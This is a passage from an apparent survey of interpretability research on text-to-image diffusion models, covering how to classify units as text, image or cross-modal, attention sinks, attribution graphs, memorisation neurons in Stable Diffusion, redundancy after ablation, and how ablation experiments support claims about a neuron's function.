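Unit A behaves like a text unit and unit B like an image unit. Unit C depends on both the prompt and the noise, but their effects add. In unit D, the effect of the prompt depends on the noise. Averaging over seeds would miss unit E, because its average is 4 for both prompts.

These shares depend on how one measures the activation. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 wherever there is a dog and 0 elsewhere, and the dog is on the left with seed 1 and on the right with seed 2. At a position on the left, the four values are 4, 0, 0 and 0, which splits the variation equally between prompt, seed and interaction. But the neuron's average over the whole picture depends only on the prompt. Interactions also depend on the scale. For example, the values 8, 4, 4 and 2 show an interaction that disappears when one takes their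 logarithms.

After the first step, the seed alone no longer determines the image input, because the latent also depends on the prompt. To separate the two inputs, an experimenter can save latents from a dog run and a cat run, then run each latent for a single step with each prompt. Checking the unprompted run of classifier-free guidance takes less compute. Its text input is always the same empty prompt, so if a neuron responds differently to dog and cat latents in that run, the difference must have come through the image input.

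A study would need far more than two prompts and two seeds. A unit that responds the same way to "dog" and "cat" may still respond differently to "watercolour", so the label "image unit" would only hold for the range of prompts tested.

### Heads that connect text to image

Several studies of the generators themselves examine cross-attention heads, which are cross-modal by design because they carry information from the prompt to image positions. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* introduces *head relevance vectors*. The vector for a concept, such as a colour or a material, contains one score for each cross-attention head in the model, giving that head's importance for the concept. These vectors rank heads by what they transmit, but they can't separate unimodal from cross-modal units because every head they cover is cross-modal.

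Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, test how Stable Diffusion's attention heads react to a change in the text. They generate a picture, remove one word from the prompt, and generate again from the same seed. Each head's "spike score" is the divergence between the distributions of its output over the tokens before and after the removal. They report that heads specialise and that the pattern changes over the denoising steps.

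Keeping the seed fixed rules out differences in the starting noise. But a high spike score shows only that a head responds to the removal, not that it causes the resulting change in the picture. If a head took 60% of its output from the word "red", its distribution must change when "red" is removed, whatever later layers do with that output. After the first step, the latents also differ, so a head may be reacting to the changed picture.

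Removing a word can also change the encoding of other words. According to *Follow the Flow* (2026), the words in a prompt sometimes take on meaning from one another in the text encoder. In "a pool by a table", the token "pool" comes to represent a pool table. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, meaning passes only from earlier words to later ones, so deleting "table" would leave "pool" unchanged. But deleting "red" from "a red door" could change the encoding of "door", so a head that draws mainly on "door" could still get a high score.

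Bae, Jo and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide heads into smaller parts. A head's value matrix and output matrix together turn a token's encoding c into an addition to the image features. A singular value decomposition splits that map into separate channels:

$$c\,W_V W_O = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(c \cdot u_k)\,v_k^{\top}$$

Each term takes a token's component along a text direction, u_k, multiplies it by a strength, σ_k, and produces an output along an image direction, v_k. If a token has a component of 2 along u_k and σ_k is 3, the head adds 6v_k, weighted by its attention to that token. Bae and colleagues found that concepts occupy a small number of these directions. A single term is about as clear an example of a cross-modal unit as a U-Net offers, since one can examine its text and image directions separately. Its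 effect still depends on the attention weights, which determine where in the picture the head adds the result.

### Attention is not influence

Researchers studying MM-DiTs often start from the tokens that receive the most attention, called *attention sinks*. A token can receive a lot of attention and change the picture a great deal without affecting how well the picture matches the prompt. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) suppressed the most-attended tokens at each step of Stable Diffusion 3 for 553 prompts. Removing the top token lowered neither the CLIP score nor two measures of human preference. Removing ten or more worsened one of the preference measures, but the CLIP score held up. The pictures changed about six times as much as when Wu and Summa masked the same number of random tokens.

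*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) covers other models. Removing sink tokens did not degrade FLUX.1's pictures. In Z-Image, the researchers removed whole heads, starting with those whose attention was most concentrated on sinks. Performance fell by 1.12% with 20 heads removed and by 5.84% with 100. Removing these heads did more harm than removing low-ranked or random ones. They may also have other functions, however, so the loss doesn't show that Z-Image needs the sink tokens themselves.

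### Text tokens that learn from the picture

The clearest conflict between wiring and response comes from Qwen-Image. Its text encoder is a vision-language model built for conversation, so the prompt arrives wrapped in a chat template. After the prompt come five template tokens, such as a marker that ends the user's turn, whose wording never changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how much attention image tokens paid to the five template tokens and to the prompt's own tokens, at every combination of step, layer and head:

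| Prompts | Average prompt tokens | Combinations where the template gets more in total | Attention per template token, relative to a prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An apple" | 2 | 98% | 4.6 times |
| GenEval | 7.9 | 89% | 6.4 times |
| DPG-Bench, long descriptions | 82.1 | 12% | 7.2 times |
| Qwen-Image-Bench, in Chinese | 60.5 | 22% | 6.2 times |

Long prompts get more total attention than the template because they have many more tokens. The template still gets more attention per token, and this advantage hardly depends on the prompt's length or language.

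The template tokens come after the prompt and can draw on it in the text encoder, so they might just contain a summary of it. Li and colleagues tested this with two swaps. When they combined one prompt's own tokens with another prompt's template tokens, the picture still followed the first prompt. They also averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and substituted the average into 40 new ones, which gave pictures with a median similarity of 0.99 to the normal ones and a mean of 0.93. The average template occasionally changed a picture's content considerably, so the template tokens contain some information about the prompt when they enter the image model, but not much.

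Li and colleagues masked attention layer by layer and transplanted attention heads between runs, and found that the template tokens gain more information inside the image model by an indirect route. In the first block, the image tokens get the prompt's meaning from its words. In the second block, the template tokens get the object's identity from the image tokens. Later image layers read this identity back from the template tokens, which help keep it stable.

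A neuron at one of these positions is a text unit by wiring, since it belongs to the text stream. But it responds largely as an image unit, because its information about the apple came through the image tokens. Its effect is on which object appears. An experimenter who scaled text-stream neurons to test how the model processes the prompt would also be scaling the information those neurons carry about the model's own image. Scoring template positions and prompt positions separately would at least reveal the difference.

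The heads that attend to the prompt's words give the opposite result. They are cross-modal by wiring and response, but Li and colleagues call them causally inert. When they removed the quarter of all heads that attended most to the prompt's words, GenEval accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. However, they removed these heads only in the late denoising steps, when the object has probably settled, so the test doesn't show that the heads are dispensable at the beginning.

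Work on another model with separate and joint text and image streams also points to the first block. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that after a small perturbation to the attention among text tokens in that block, the images remained plausible but no longer followed the prompt reliably. This is the textual effect described above. All three criteria roughly agree here because the edit alters an operation among text tokens before the streams have mixed much.

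### Tracing a feature back to its sources

*DifFRACT* measures more precisely where a unit's activation comes from. It trains the sparse transcoders introduced earlier for both streams in the first 16 blocks of FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast version that needs four denoising steps. For a chosen transcoder feature at one position and step, it then breaks the feature's input down into contributions from earlier features in both streams.

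To make this breakdown exact, *DifFRACT* holds the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had for that picture. The rest of the calculation is then linear for the features that are active. An earlier feature contributes

$$A = z\,(g \odot \text{gate})^{\top} f,$$

where z is its activation, f is the direction it writes to, "gate" is the block's gate, and g is the gradient of the target feature's input with respect to the next block's input. For example, take z = 2, f = (0.5, 1), a gate of (1, 0.5) and a gradient of (0.8, 0.4). The product of gradient and gate is (0.8, 0.2), so the contribution is 2 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 1.2. If all the contributions add up to 3, this feature supplies 40% of the total.

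Because text and image tokens share the attention operation, some of these links run from text features to image features and others run the opposite way. Adding up the contributions from text features and from image features could give a modality score. But a text-stream feature may hold information from the image, as with Qwen-Image's template tokens, so the score would have to trace the links back to the original prompt tokens and noisy image patches, which the graphs include as separate sources.

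Holding the attention weights fixed hides any effect the text has by changing them. If the word "left" influences a picture by changing which parts of the image each position attends to, the graph omits that influence. A feature could then appear to depend only on the image even though the text determined which part of the image it received.

The team tested the proposed pathways by scaling features. A negative factor reverses a feature's contribution. In ten experiments, people compared edited and unedited pictures generated from the same seed, without knowing which edit they were seeing. Five experiments had three annotators each, and their pairwise agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.71 to 0.80.

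One test concerned colour priors, a model's tendency to give an object its usual colour whatever the prompt asks for. With the same number of features edited, those chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time. The graph's links therefore seem to contain information about function that activity alone doesn't provide. The colour result also held in FLUX.1 [dev] and was in the same direction in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, although only a vision-language model judged those pictures.

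The graphs also show computation shifting from the prompt to the image as denoising proceeds. A feature's modality may therefore change between steps, because its sources may be mostly textual at the first step and mostly visual at the last.

These experiments don't show how many features are cross-modal. The team looked through about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and pursued those that suggested a testable idea. The graphs also leave out the last three two-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks, where text and image tokens share weights, so the distinction by wiring no longer applies.

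### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have sorted a denoising network's individual neurons into text, image and cross-modal classes and then scaled each class to see how the picture changes, so there is no direct evidence of what these classes do in an image generator.

Yan and colleagues came closest, with an experiment on the input to Stable Diffusion 2. They encoded the prompt "Please draw an animal" and a reference picture of a horse, then mixed the picture's values into the prompt's encoding at the coordinates of one class at a time. Mixing at the text-dominant coordinates produced a clear horse without the reference's background. Mixing at the image-dominant coordinates added visual details, such as a fur-like pattern in the background, and strong mixing distorted the picture.

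This looks like a division between subject and texture, but the only evidence is example pictures, with no random coordinates for comparison. The paper also contradicts itself on two points. In its formula, the prompt gets more weight as α rises, but in its descriptions, the horse's influence grows with α. For sketch and oil-painting references, the text-dominant coordinates don't transfer the style according to the main text, but they do according to a caption.

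The edit is also applied to the prompt's encoding, before the denoising network. In normal use that encoding comes entirely from text, so "image-dominant" describes how strongly a coordinate responds to pictures in CLIP, not whether it processes the image in Stable Diffusion. If the denoiser has its own image-only neurons for fur or wood grain, this experiment could not have found them.

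## Can other neurons take over when some are removed?

If switching off a neuron hardly changes an image, the neuron may have nothing to do with that image, or it may share its function with other neurons. The second case is *redundancy* if the other neurons were already performing the function, and *compensation* if they start performing it, or do more of it, only after the first neuron is switched off.

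### Two neurons, one feature

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two neurons, A and B, produce the stripes on a cat. Both are active in the intact model, and the network could combine them in several ways (1 means that the stripes appear):

| Arrangement | Intact | A off | B off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
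| Only A matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither matters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating one neuron at a time gives the same results in the first row as in the last, so in the first row it would wrongly suggest that A and B have nothing to do with stripes. Ablating both removes the stripes in each of the first three rows, so that result alone could wrongly suggest that stripes need both neurons, or that B matters when only A does.

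It helps to compare the damage from removing both neurons, A and B, with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The first minus the second is 1 if either neuron is enough, −1 if both are needed, and 0 in the other two cases. Separating redundancy from compensation also requires recording B's activation when A is removed. It stays the same if B was already doing the job (redundancy) and rises if B was a dormant backup (compensation).

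In language models, other components can take over when some are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the right name. Removing the three attention heads that normally write the name changed the model's margin in favour of the right answer, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in any test of single components in the intact model. The repair is usually incomplete, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes it as imperfect and noisy.

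### Memorised pictures as a test case

It is hard to tell whether an image generator has repaired an ordinary picture of a cat, because there is no single correct picture to compare it with. Memorised training images avoid this problem because, for some captions from its training data, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces the original image almost exactly, whatever the starting noise.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, used 500 memorised prompts to look for the neurons responsible for memorisation. They measured copying with SSCD, a similarity score from a network trained to detect copied images. A prompt counts as *verbatim* memorised if the closest of ten generated images scores above 0.7 against the training image. The others count as *template* memorised, meaning the model repeats a composition or an object but varies the rest.

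NeMo, the method of Hintersdorf and colleagues, searches the value projections of the seven cross-attention layers in the first half and middle of the U-Net. They chose these layers by setting whole layers to zero. The first and seventh value layers affected copying most, while the nine in the second half hardly affected it. Zeroing key layers also reduced copying, but often made the pictures stop matching the prompt.

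NeMo doesn't need to generate complete pictures, because memorised prompts already behave unusually at the first denoising step. The difference between the predicted noise and the starting noise,

$$\delta = \epsilon_\theta(z_T, c) - z_T,$$

looks much the same for every seed and already resembles the final picture. NeMo compares these differences with SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity between images. The cut-off for memorisation is 0.428, one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary prompts. The search then runs as follows:

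1. For each neuron, average the size of its activation over the prompt's tokens, and count how many standard deviations this is from the neuron's average on ordinary prompts.
2. Set all neurons more than 5 standard deviations away to zero, and compare the first step with that of the intact model.
3. If the similarity is still above the cut-off, lower the limit of 5 by 0.25, add the most active neurons in each layer, and try again.
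4. Once the similarity is low enough, switch the selected neurons back on, first one layer at a time and then one neuron at a time. Drop any whose return leaves the similarity below the cut-off.

The search in step 3 also includes the most active neurons because some neurons vary so much on ordinary prompts that even a very high activation is not an outlier for them.

The last step reduces the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for verbatim prompts, and from 674.5 to 21 for template prompts. Only one neuron remains for 28 verbatim prompts, and two-thirds of verbatim prompts have five or fewer. About a third of template prompts have 50 or more. Most of the neurons for verbatim prompts are in the first value layers, while deeper layers matter more for template prompts.

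Two neurons in the first value layer together account for 17% of the verbatim prompts. One is associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. A neuron linked to so many different pictures probably responds to a type of caption rather than storing any one picture.

### What silencing them did

The team generated ten images per prompt with new seeds, and compared the selected neurons with an equal number of random ones from the same layers. The table gives medians:

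| Prompts | Neurons set to zero | Similarity to the training image | Similarity to the intact model's image | Similarity between seeds | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | None | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Verbatim | Random | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Verbatim | Selected | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Template | None | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Template | Random | 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
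| Template | Selected | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

For verbatim prompts, silencing about four neurons stopped the copying. The model then produced a different picture for each seed, and the match with the prompt barely changed. Silencing random neurons had almost no effect.

For template prompts, the similarity to the training image was already close to zero before the edit. Only the similarity to the intact model's picture fell sharply, and any large change to the picture would lower that score. The selected neurons affect these pictures, but these scores don't show that the template itself is gone.

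Verbatim copying is also fragile. Adding four random tokens to the prompt, without touching any neuron, lowered the similarity to the training image to the same 0.09. Since the link between a caption and its picture is fairly easy to break, breaking it may be only weak evidence of where the picture is stored.

Weakening the neurons instead of silencing them worked only when their activations were reduced to a small fraction of normal. With the activations at 75%, 50% and 25% of their normal size, the similarity for verbatim prompts was 0.79, 0.62 and 0.20. Reversing the sign of the activations reduced the similarity no further than setting them to zero.

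To check whether silencing memorisation neurons harms other images, Hintersdorf and colleagues silenced up to 750 of them at once and generated pictures from ordinary captions. Image quality, measured by FID and KID, varied only slightly, much as it did when they silenced 750 random neurons.

### Does anything replace the missing neurons?

Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that other neurons can replace the silenced ones when the prompt is ordinary, but that none do so when the prompt is memorised, which is why the copy of the training image disappears.

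The evidence for the first half comes from comparing each cross-attention layer's output on 500 ordinary prompts with and without the top memorisation neurons. Even with 100 neurons silenced, the cosine similarity between the two outputs was 0.98 or 0.99 in every layer, compared with 0.99 for random neurons.

This shows that ordinary prompts don't depend much on these neurons, but not that other neurons take over when they are removed. A layer's output is a long vector, and removing a few entries barely changes its direction. For example, if ten entries in a vector of 320 equal entries are set to zero, its cosine similarity to the original is still √(310/320) ≈ 0.98, although nothing has replaced them. NeMo also mostly picks neurons that are unusually active on memorised prompts, so they probably contribute less to ordinary ones.

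Other value neurons in this model cannot compensate for a removed one, because their values depend only on the encoded prompt and their own fixed weights. They could still be redundant if they already carried the same information. Any compensation would have to come from parts of the network that receive the altered image features, such as later convolutions or feed-forward layers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that even apparent self-repair in language models reflects a capacity that is always present and that the ablation only exposes.

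The second half of the conclusion fits the 28 prompts with a single neuron, as long as the original prompt is used. For larger sets, the opposite seems to hold, because NeMo keeps a neuron in the set only if switching it back on, while the rest of the set stays off, raises the similarity above the cut-off again. So in a final set of four, any one neuron can usually keep the first step close to the memorised one without the other three. This at least partly matches the "either neuron is enough" row of the cat table, but one neuron may not restore the full copy, since the similarity only has to cross the cut-off.

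The rule also means that when NeMo returns a single neuron, copying needs that neuron but may need many others just as much. Suppose copying needs both A and B, and both are switched off. NeMo switches A back on, but the similarity stays low because B is still off, so it drops A from the set. It then switches B on, the similarity rises, and B stays in the set. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead.

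The paper also reports a few exceptions, mostly template prompts, for which NeMo selected more than 100 neurons and silencing them all did not remove the memorised content. Other parts of the model could evidently still produce it.

To test directly for replacement, one could use Gong and colleagues' method to measure the effect of ablating each remaining unit before and after removing NeMo's neurons, and look for units whose ablation has a larger effect afterwards.

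### The same picture from different inputs

The main challenge to NeMo comes from *Finding DoRI* (2025), by Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, who include all five NeMo authors. It argues that memorisation is not local. The team tested NeMo and a pruning method by Chavhan and colleagues, which uses the same Wanda score as ConceptPrune to delete weights in the feed-forward layers. After pruning, they searched for text encodings other than the original caption's that would make the model reproduce the memorised image.

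The table gives the share of verbatim memorised images that the model still copied, meaning that at least one of ten attempts scored above 0.7:

| Model | Pruning | Original prompt | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 98% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | None | 100% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
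| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Nearly every image that NeMo seemed to have removed was still in the model. Even with the original prompt, version 1.4 still generated a fifth of the images at least once in ten attempts, which the medians in the first paper did not show.

A search of this kind could supply the picture itself, much as a Cones mask may hold information from the reference photographs. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore ran the same search for images that the model had not memorised, and it reproduced at most 2% of them. A search about ten times as long can reproduce arbitrary images, so the result depends on keeping the search short. With a short search, the difference between memorised and non-memorised images is strong evidence that the pruned model still contained the memorised pictures.

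Pruning more didn't solve the problem. When the team repeated NeMo on the newly found inputs and silenced the additional neurons too, the model still produced the images. Raising the share of weights that Wanda deletes from 1% to 10% stopped this, but it seriously damaged the model's other pictures.

Wanda's success on the original prompts also casts doubt on an earlier finding. Hintersdorf and colleagues silenced many neurons in convolutional and fully connected layers, including a random half of the neurons in individual convolutional layers. The model still produced the memorised pictures, though at lower quality, and the team saw no sign of memorisation in those layers. Yet deleting a small, well-chosen set of weights in the fully connected layers stops the model from copying when it is given the original prompt. As in the first row of the cat table, the lack of an effect was poor evidence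 that the units were irrelevant.

### Do those inputs use the same neurons?

Kowalczuk and colleagues collected 100 different inputs that all produced the same memorised image. For reference, they used 100 captions that each belonged to a different memorised image. They compared the activations within each group at the first denoising step, using the same starting noise each time. If a picture had its own fixed set of neurons, the activations should have been much more similar in the first group than in the second. In the value layers, however, the activations differed about as much in both groups. In the feed-forward layers, they differed slightly less in the first group.

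The result for the value layers is not very surprising, because a value neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the text encoding. Encodings that lie far apart will normally produce different activations, whatever image the model generates, and these inputs lay even further apart than random ones. The feed-forward layers are a fairer test because they also process the image features, but even there the difference between the groups was small.

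The team also ran both pruning methods on each input and measured the agreement between the selected weights as a Jaccard similarity:

- For Wanda, agreement between inputs for the same image was below 0.6 in most layers.
- For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first value layer and above 0.8 in the others.

NeMo's high agreement figures are partly an artefact, because the team counts two empty selections as perfect agreement and NeMo found no neurons for verbatim prompts in layers 2, 6 and 7.

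These overlaps are still far above chance, since two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an agreement of about 0.005. Different inputs for the same picture therefore share many of the selected weights, but captions for different pictures shared about as many, so the overlap can't be evidence of where a particular picture is stored. For Wanda, part of the overlap arises because the score includes the weight's size, as with Liao and colleagues' masks.

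Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that removing a picture requires changes to the whole model. They fine-tuned all the weights so that inputs that had triggered a copy would produce similar but new pictures. Afterwards their search recovered only 2% of the images in version 1.4 and 6% in version 2.0, and FID in version 1.4 improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Training small add-on matrices instead didn't work. The results from fine-tuning all the weights show that training the whole model is sufficient, but showing that it is necessary would require a comparison with the same training restricted to particular layers.

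The two papers' findings can be reconciled. NeMo's neurons sit where the prompt enters the image network, and the first paper already proposed that they trigger the copying while other parts carry it out. Silencing them stops one caption from producing the picture, but other inputs can still produce it through a route that existed before the edit. This is evidence of redundancy, not of neurons changing their role to compensate for the silenced ones.

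### Heads and duplicated tokens

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) defend localisation in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*. They compare each cross-attention head's attention maps in the prompted and unprompted runs. For memorised prompts, the maps of a few heads in the first four layers differ unusually strongly. Silencing the three heads in a layer whose maps differed most reduced copying far more than silencing three random ones, and silencing the three whose maps differed least had almost no effect.

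For their main results, the team removed only the prompt-specific part of the selected heads' output. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this gave the following averages:

| Layers edited | Similarity to the training image | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 |
| First four (0–3) | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Layers 4–7 | 0.426 | 0.269 |
| Layers 8–11 | 0.441 | 0.293 |
| Layers 12–15 | 0.396 | 0.297 |
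| All of 4–15 | 0.218 | 0.193 |

The lower rows allow a rough check for redundancy. Removing the three later groups one at a time lowers the similarity by 0.086, 0.071 and 0.116, or 0.273 in total, while removing them together lowers it by 0.295. If one group could fully take over from another, the joint effect would be much larger than the sum, as it was for GPT-2's backup heads. There is little sign of that here, although the fall in the CLIP score suggests that some of the joint effect comes from losing the prompt's content altogether.

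The selected heads contain 61% of the neurons that NeMo finds, and 77% of those in the first four layers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads per layer, so three random heads would contain 37.5% on average. The two methods therefore agree fairly well on the location. But Lian and colleagues tested only the captions, and they don't cite *Finding DoRI*. Their results support a bottleneck between caption and picture, but don't show whether other inputs can bypass it. They also tried the method on Stable Diffusion 3, but only 32 of the 500 prompts produced even moderately close copies, so this is weak evidence about transformers.

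The bottleneck may differ between prompts. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) links memorisation to attention concentrated on a few trigger tokens, but finds no fixed rule for redistributing it that suits all memorised prompts.

Some redundancy exists before the prompt reaches the image network. Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills unused token positions by repeating the end-of-text token, whose encoding summarises the whole caption. Kim and No (2026) explain in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that the known memorised prompts are all shorter than 40 tokens, so each comes with more than 30 near-copies of this encoding.

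Kim and No replaced the encodings of the prompt's own words with zeros, and the pictures remained fairly similar to the originals, with an average SSCD of 0.42. When they kept those words and zeroed the end token and the near-copies of it used as padding, similarity fell to 0.04 and the pictures broke down. The caption's meaning was still reaching the network through the padding in the first test, so a researcher who tested only the words could wrongly conclude that the caption plays little part in the copying. Exact copying largely disappears in version 2.1, whose padding no longer repeats the end token, but that model's training data also contained fewer duplicates, so the padding may not be the only reason.

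Removing one of the 30 near-copies would probably change little, because the others carry almost the same information. A value neuron has a separate value for every token, so setting the neuron to zero removes its contribution from every token at once. This may help explain why silencing a few neurons can stop a caption from producing its picture, even though the network receives the caption's meaning dozens of times.

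## What must an edit show before a neuron can be given a function?

Silencing about four neurons stopped one caption from making Stable Diffusion copy a training picture, but other inputs still produced the same picture. The neurons were necessary for that caption to produce the picture, but not for the model to produce it at all. Calling them "responsible for" the picture could mean either kind of necessity. It could also mean several other things, each of which needs its own test.

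### Five claims

Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of units produces wood grain. An experiment could support any of these claims:

| Claim about the units | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with grain | Record their activations on new prompts with and without grain | Whether the model uses this activity |
| Contribute to grain | Scale them by several factors and see the grain change steadily, and by more than with random units | Whether the grain would survive without them |
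| Necessary for grain | Ablate them in an otherwise intact model and see the grain disappear | Whether other things disappear too |
| Sufficient for grain | Activate them for a prompt without grain and see grain appear | Whether the model normally makes grain this way |
| Specific to grain | Score other properties after the same edit, and score grain after edits to other units | Any property that nobody scored |

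A unit can pass one test and fail another. The first convolution in a U-Net is necessary for wood grain, but it is not specific, because everything else in the picture needs it too. If two groups of units are redundant, so that either can produce the grain alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. A unit that supplies a tenth of the grain contributes to it without being necessary or sufficient.

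Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the network. Activating the group of neurons can add wood grain to a plastic chair only because other layers produce the chair and turn the signal into pixels. A stricter test leaves the group intact and silences all comparable neurons.

### What to put in place of an activation

An ablation has to replace an activation with something, and researchers disagree about whether zero or the average does less harm. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) trims a language model down to the parts that one task needs, and reports that zero ablation was too aggressive, so the trimmed model had to keep more parts to perform well. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, setting channels to zero did significantly less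 damage than setting them to their averages.

Both results make sense if the networks contain different kinds of neuron. Here are two invented ones:

| Invented neuron | Values | Average | Change in a picture without grain: zero / mean | Change in a picture with grain: zero / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 with grain (one picture in ten), otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 / +1 | −10 / −9 |
| Q | Always 10 | 10 | −10 / 0 | −10 / 0 |

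Zero ablation makes Q look essential to every picture, while mean ablation makes it look irrelevant. For P, zero ablation is the cleaner edit, because mean ablation adds a little grain activity to pictures that should have none. Mean ablation of one such neuron would hardly matter, but applying it to a whole layer of them would add traces of many things to every picture. This may be what happened in the classifiers.

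The average also depends on the reference prompts used to compute it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes information that varies across these prompts and preserves information that is constant. If every reference prompt describes a wooden table, P's average is 10 and mean ablation leaves the grain untouched, so the researcher might conclude that P has nothing to do with grain.

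Even a replacement value that is normal for one neuron can be abnormal in combination with the values of other neurons. If two neurons always have equal values, setting one to its average of 3 while the other is at 6 gives later layers a pair they never received in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that nearly any edit to an internal component has this problem. Some of the change in the picture may therefore result from the abnormal combination.

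Repeating the experiment with another replacement value is a sensible precaution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this for language models, rerunning its main zero-ablation experiments with averages in place of zeros. Another option is to reduce the activations without removing them entirely. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), halving the activations of components changed a model's outputs in much the same way as zeroing them. If halving a group's activations weakens the grain in the same pictures where zeroing them removes it, an abnormal input is a less likely explanation.

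### Choosing and judging on the same prompts

If none of the 1,280 neurons in a layer had anything to do with wood grain, about 58 would still differ in activation by more than two standard errors between prompts with and without grain, by chance alone. They would look like grain neurons on those prompts but not on others. A researcher therefore has to choose neurons on one set of prompts and test them on another, with new objects, wording and noise seeds. For example, editing neurons chosen using wooden tables should also change the grain on oak doors and violins.

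A random control can be unfair for a related reason. Wang and Veitch started from an existing method for making a language model more truthful. It selects the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then shifts their activations along the directions that separate the two. Applying the same shift to 16 random heads worked much worse, which seemed to show that the selected heads were special.

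But the same activations were used to choose the heads and to set the direction of the push, so a head that separates the answers poorly also gets a poorly estimated push. When Wang and Veitch trained the best possible push for each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five worked as well as an edit trained on all the heads. A random control in an image model should likewise use an edit that suits the random units as well as the original edit suits the selected ones.

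### Two groups and two properties

An edit can remove wood grain just by damaging the whole picture. The standard way to address this is a *double dissociation*. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), this requires that ablating one part selectively impairs one task, while ablating another part selectively impairs the other task.

The invented numbers below give the percentage of pictures in which a texture checker finds wood grain and the percentage in which an object detector finds the table. Each random control has as many units as the group it matches, from the same layers and with activations of similar size.

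| Units set to zero (invented data) | Grain found | Table found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 90 |
| Group A | 40 | 88 |
| Group B | 77 | 45 |
| Random units matched to A | 78 | 89 |
| Random units matched to B | 79 | 88 |

Removing A costs 40 points of grain and 2 points of table. Removing B costs 3 points of grain and 45 of table. One can combine the four losses into a single number:

$$D = (40 - 2) - (3 - 45) = 80$$

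For the random controls, the same calculation gives (2 − 1) − (1 − 2) = 2. General damage can't easily explain the earlier large value, because damage that removes grain first would not switch to removing the table first when B is edited.

Now keep the first two rows and change the rest:

| Units set to zero (invented data) | Grain found | Table found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 90 |
| Group A | 40 | 88 |
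| Group B | 35 | 84 |
| Random units matched to A | 43 | 87 |
| Random units matched to B | 41 | 88 |

Group A has the same scores as before, so someone who reported only the first two rows could call it a texture group in both cases. But in the second table, removing any units harms the grain and not the pictured table, and D is −1. Grain is more fragile, because a slight blur removes it while the detector can still recognise a blurred table. A stronger edit would probably make the pictured table disappear too, so it helps to test several strengths.

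Even a real double dissociation doesn't prove that there are two separate functions. *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014) argues that in brain imaging, a single process can produce this pattern if activity in a region rises and then falls as demand on the process grows. It recommends adding a third factor to the experiment, which makes such a single-process explanation very implausible.

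Something similar could happen in an image model. Suppose removing A makes the whole picture smoother, so that the grain disappears but the table is still recognisable. Suppose removing B makes the picture rougher, so that it passes the texture check but the detector misses the table. The scores would look like those in the first table, although both groups affect only roughness. One could test for this by amplifying A. If the groups push roughness in opposite directions, the detector should then miss the table, much as it does when B is removed.

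Beating a random control is an easier test. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) damaged units associated with two types of aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury. The targeted damage lowered scores on an aphasia test more than random damage of the same size. But in one model, OLMo, the scores for the two types fell to similarly low levels as the damage grew to 2% of units. The units clearly mattered, but this result doesn't separate their functions. The test score measures overall severity, so the symptoms could still have differed.

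The reversed pruning test by Chavhan and colleagues comes closest to showing a double dissociation between style and object in image models, but it does so only in example images.

### One neuron, several meanings

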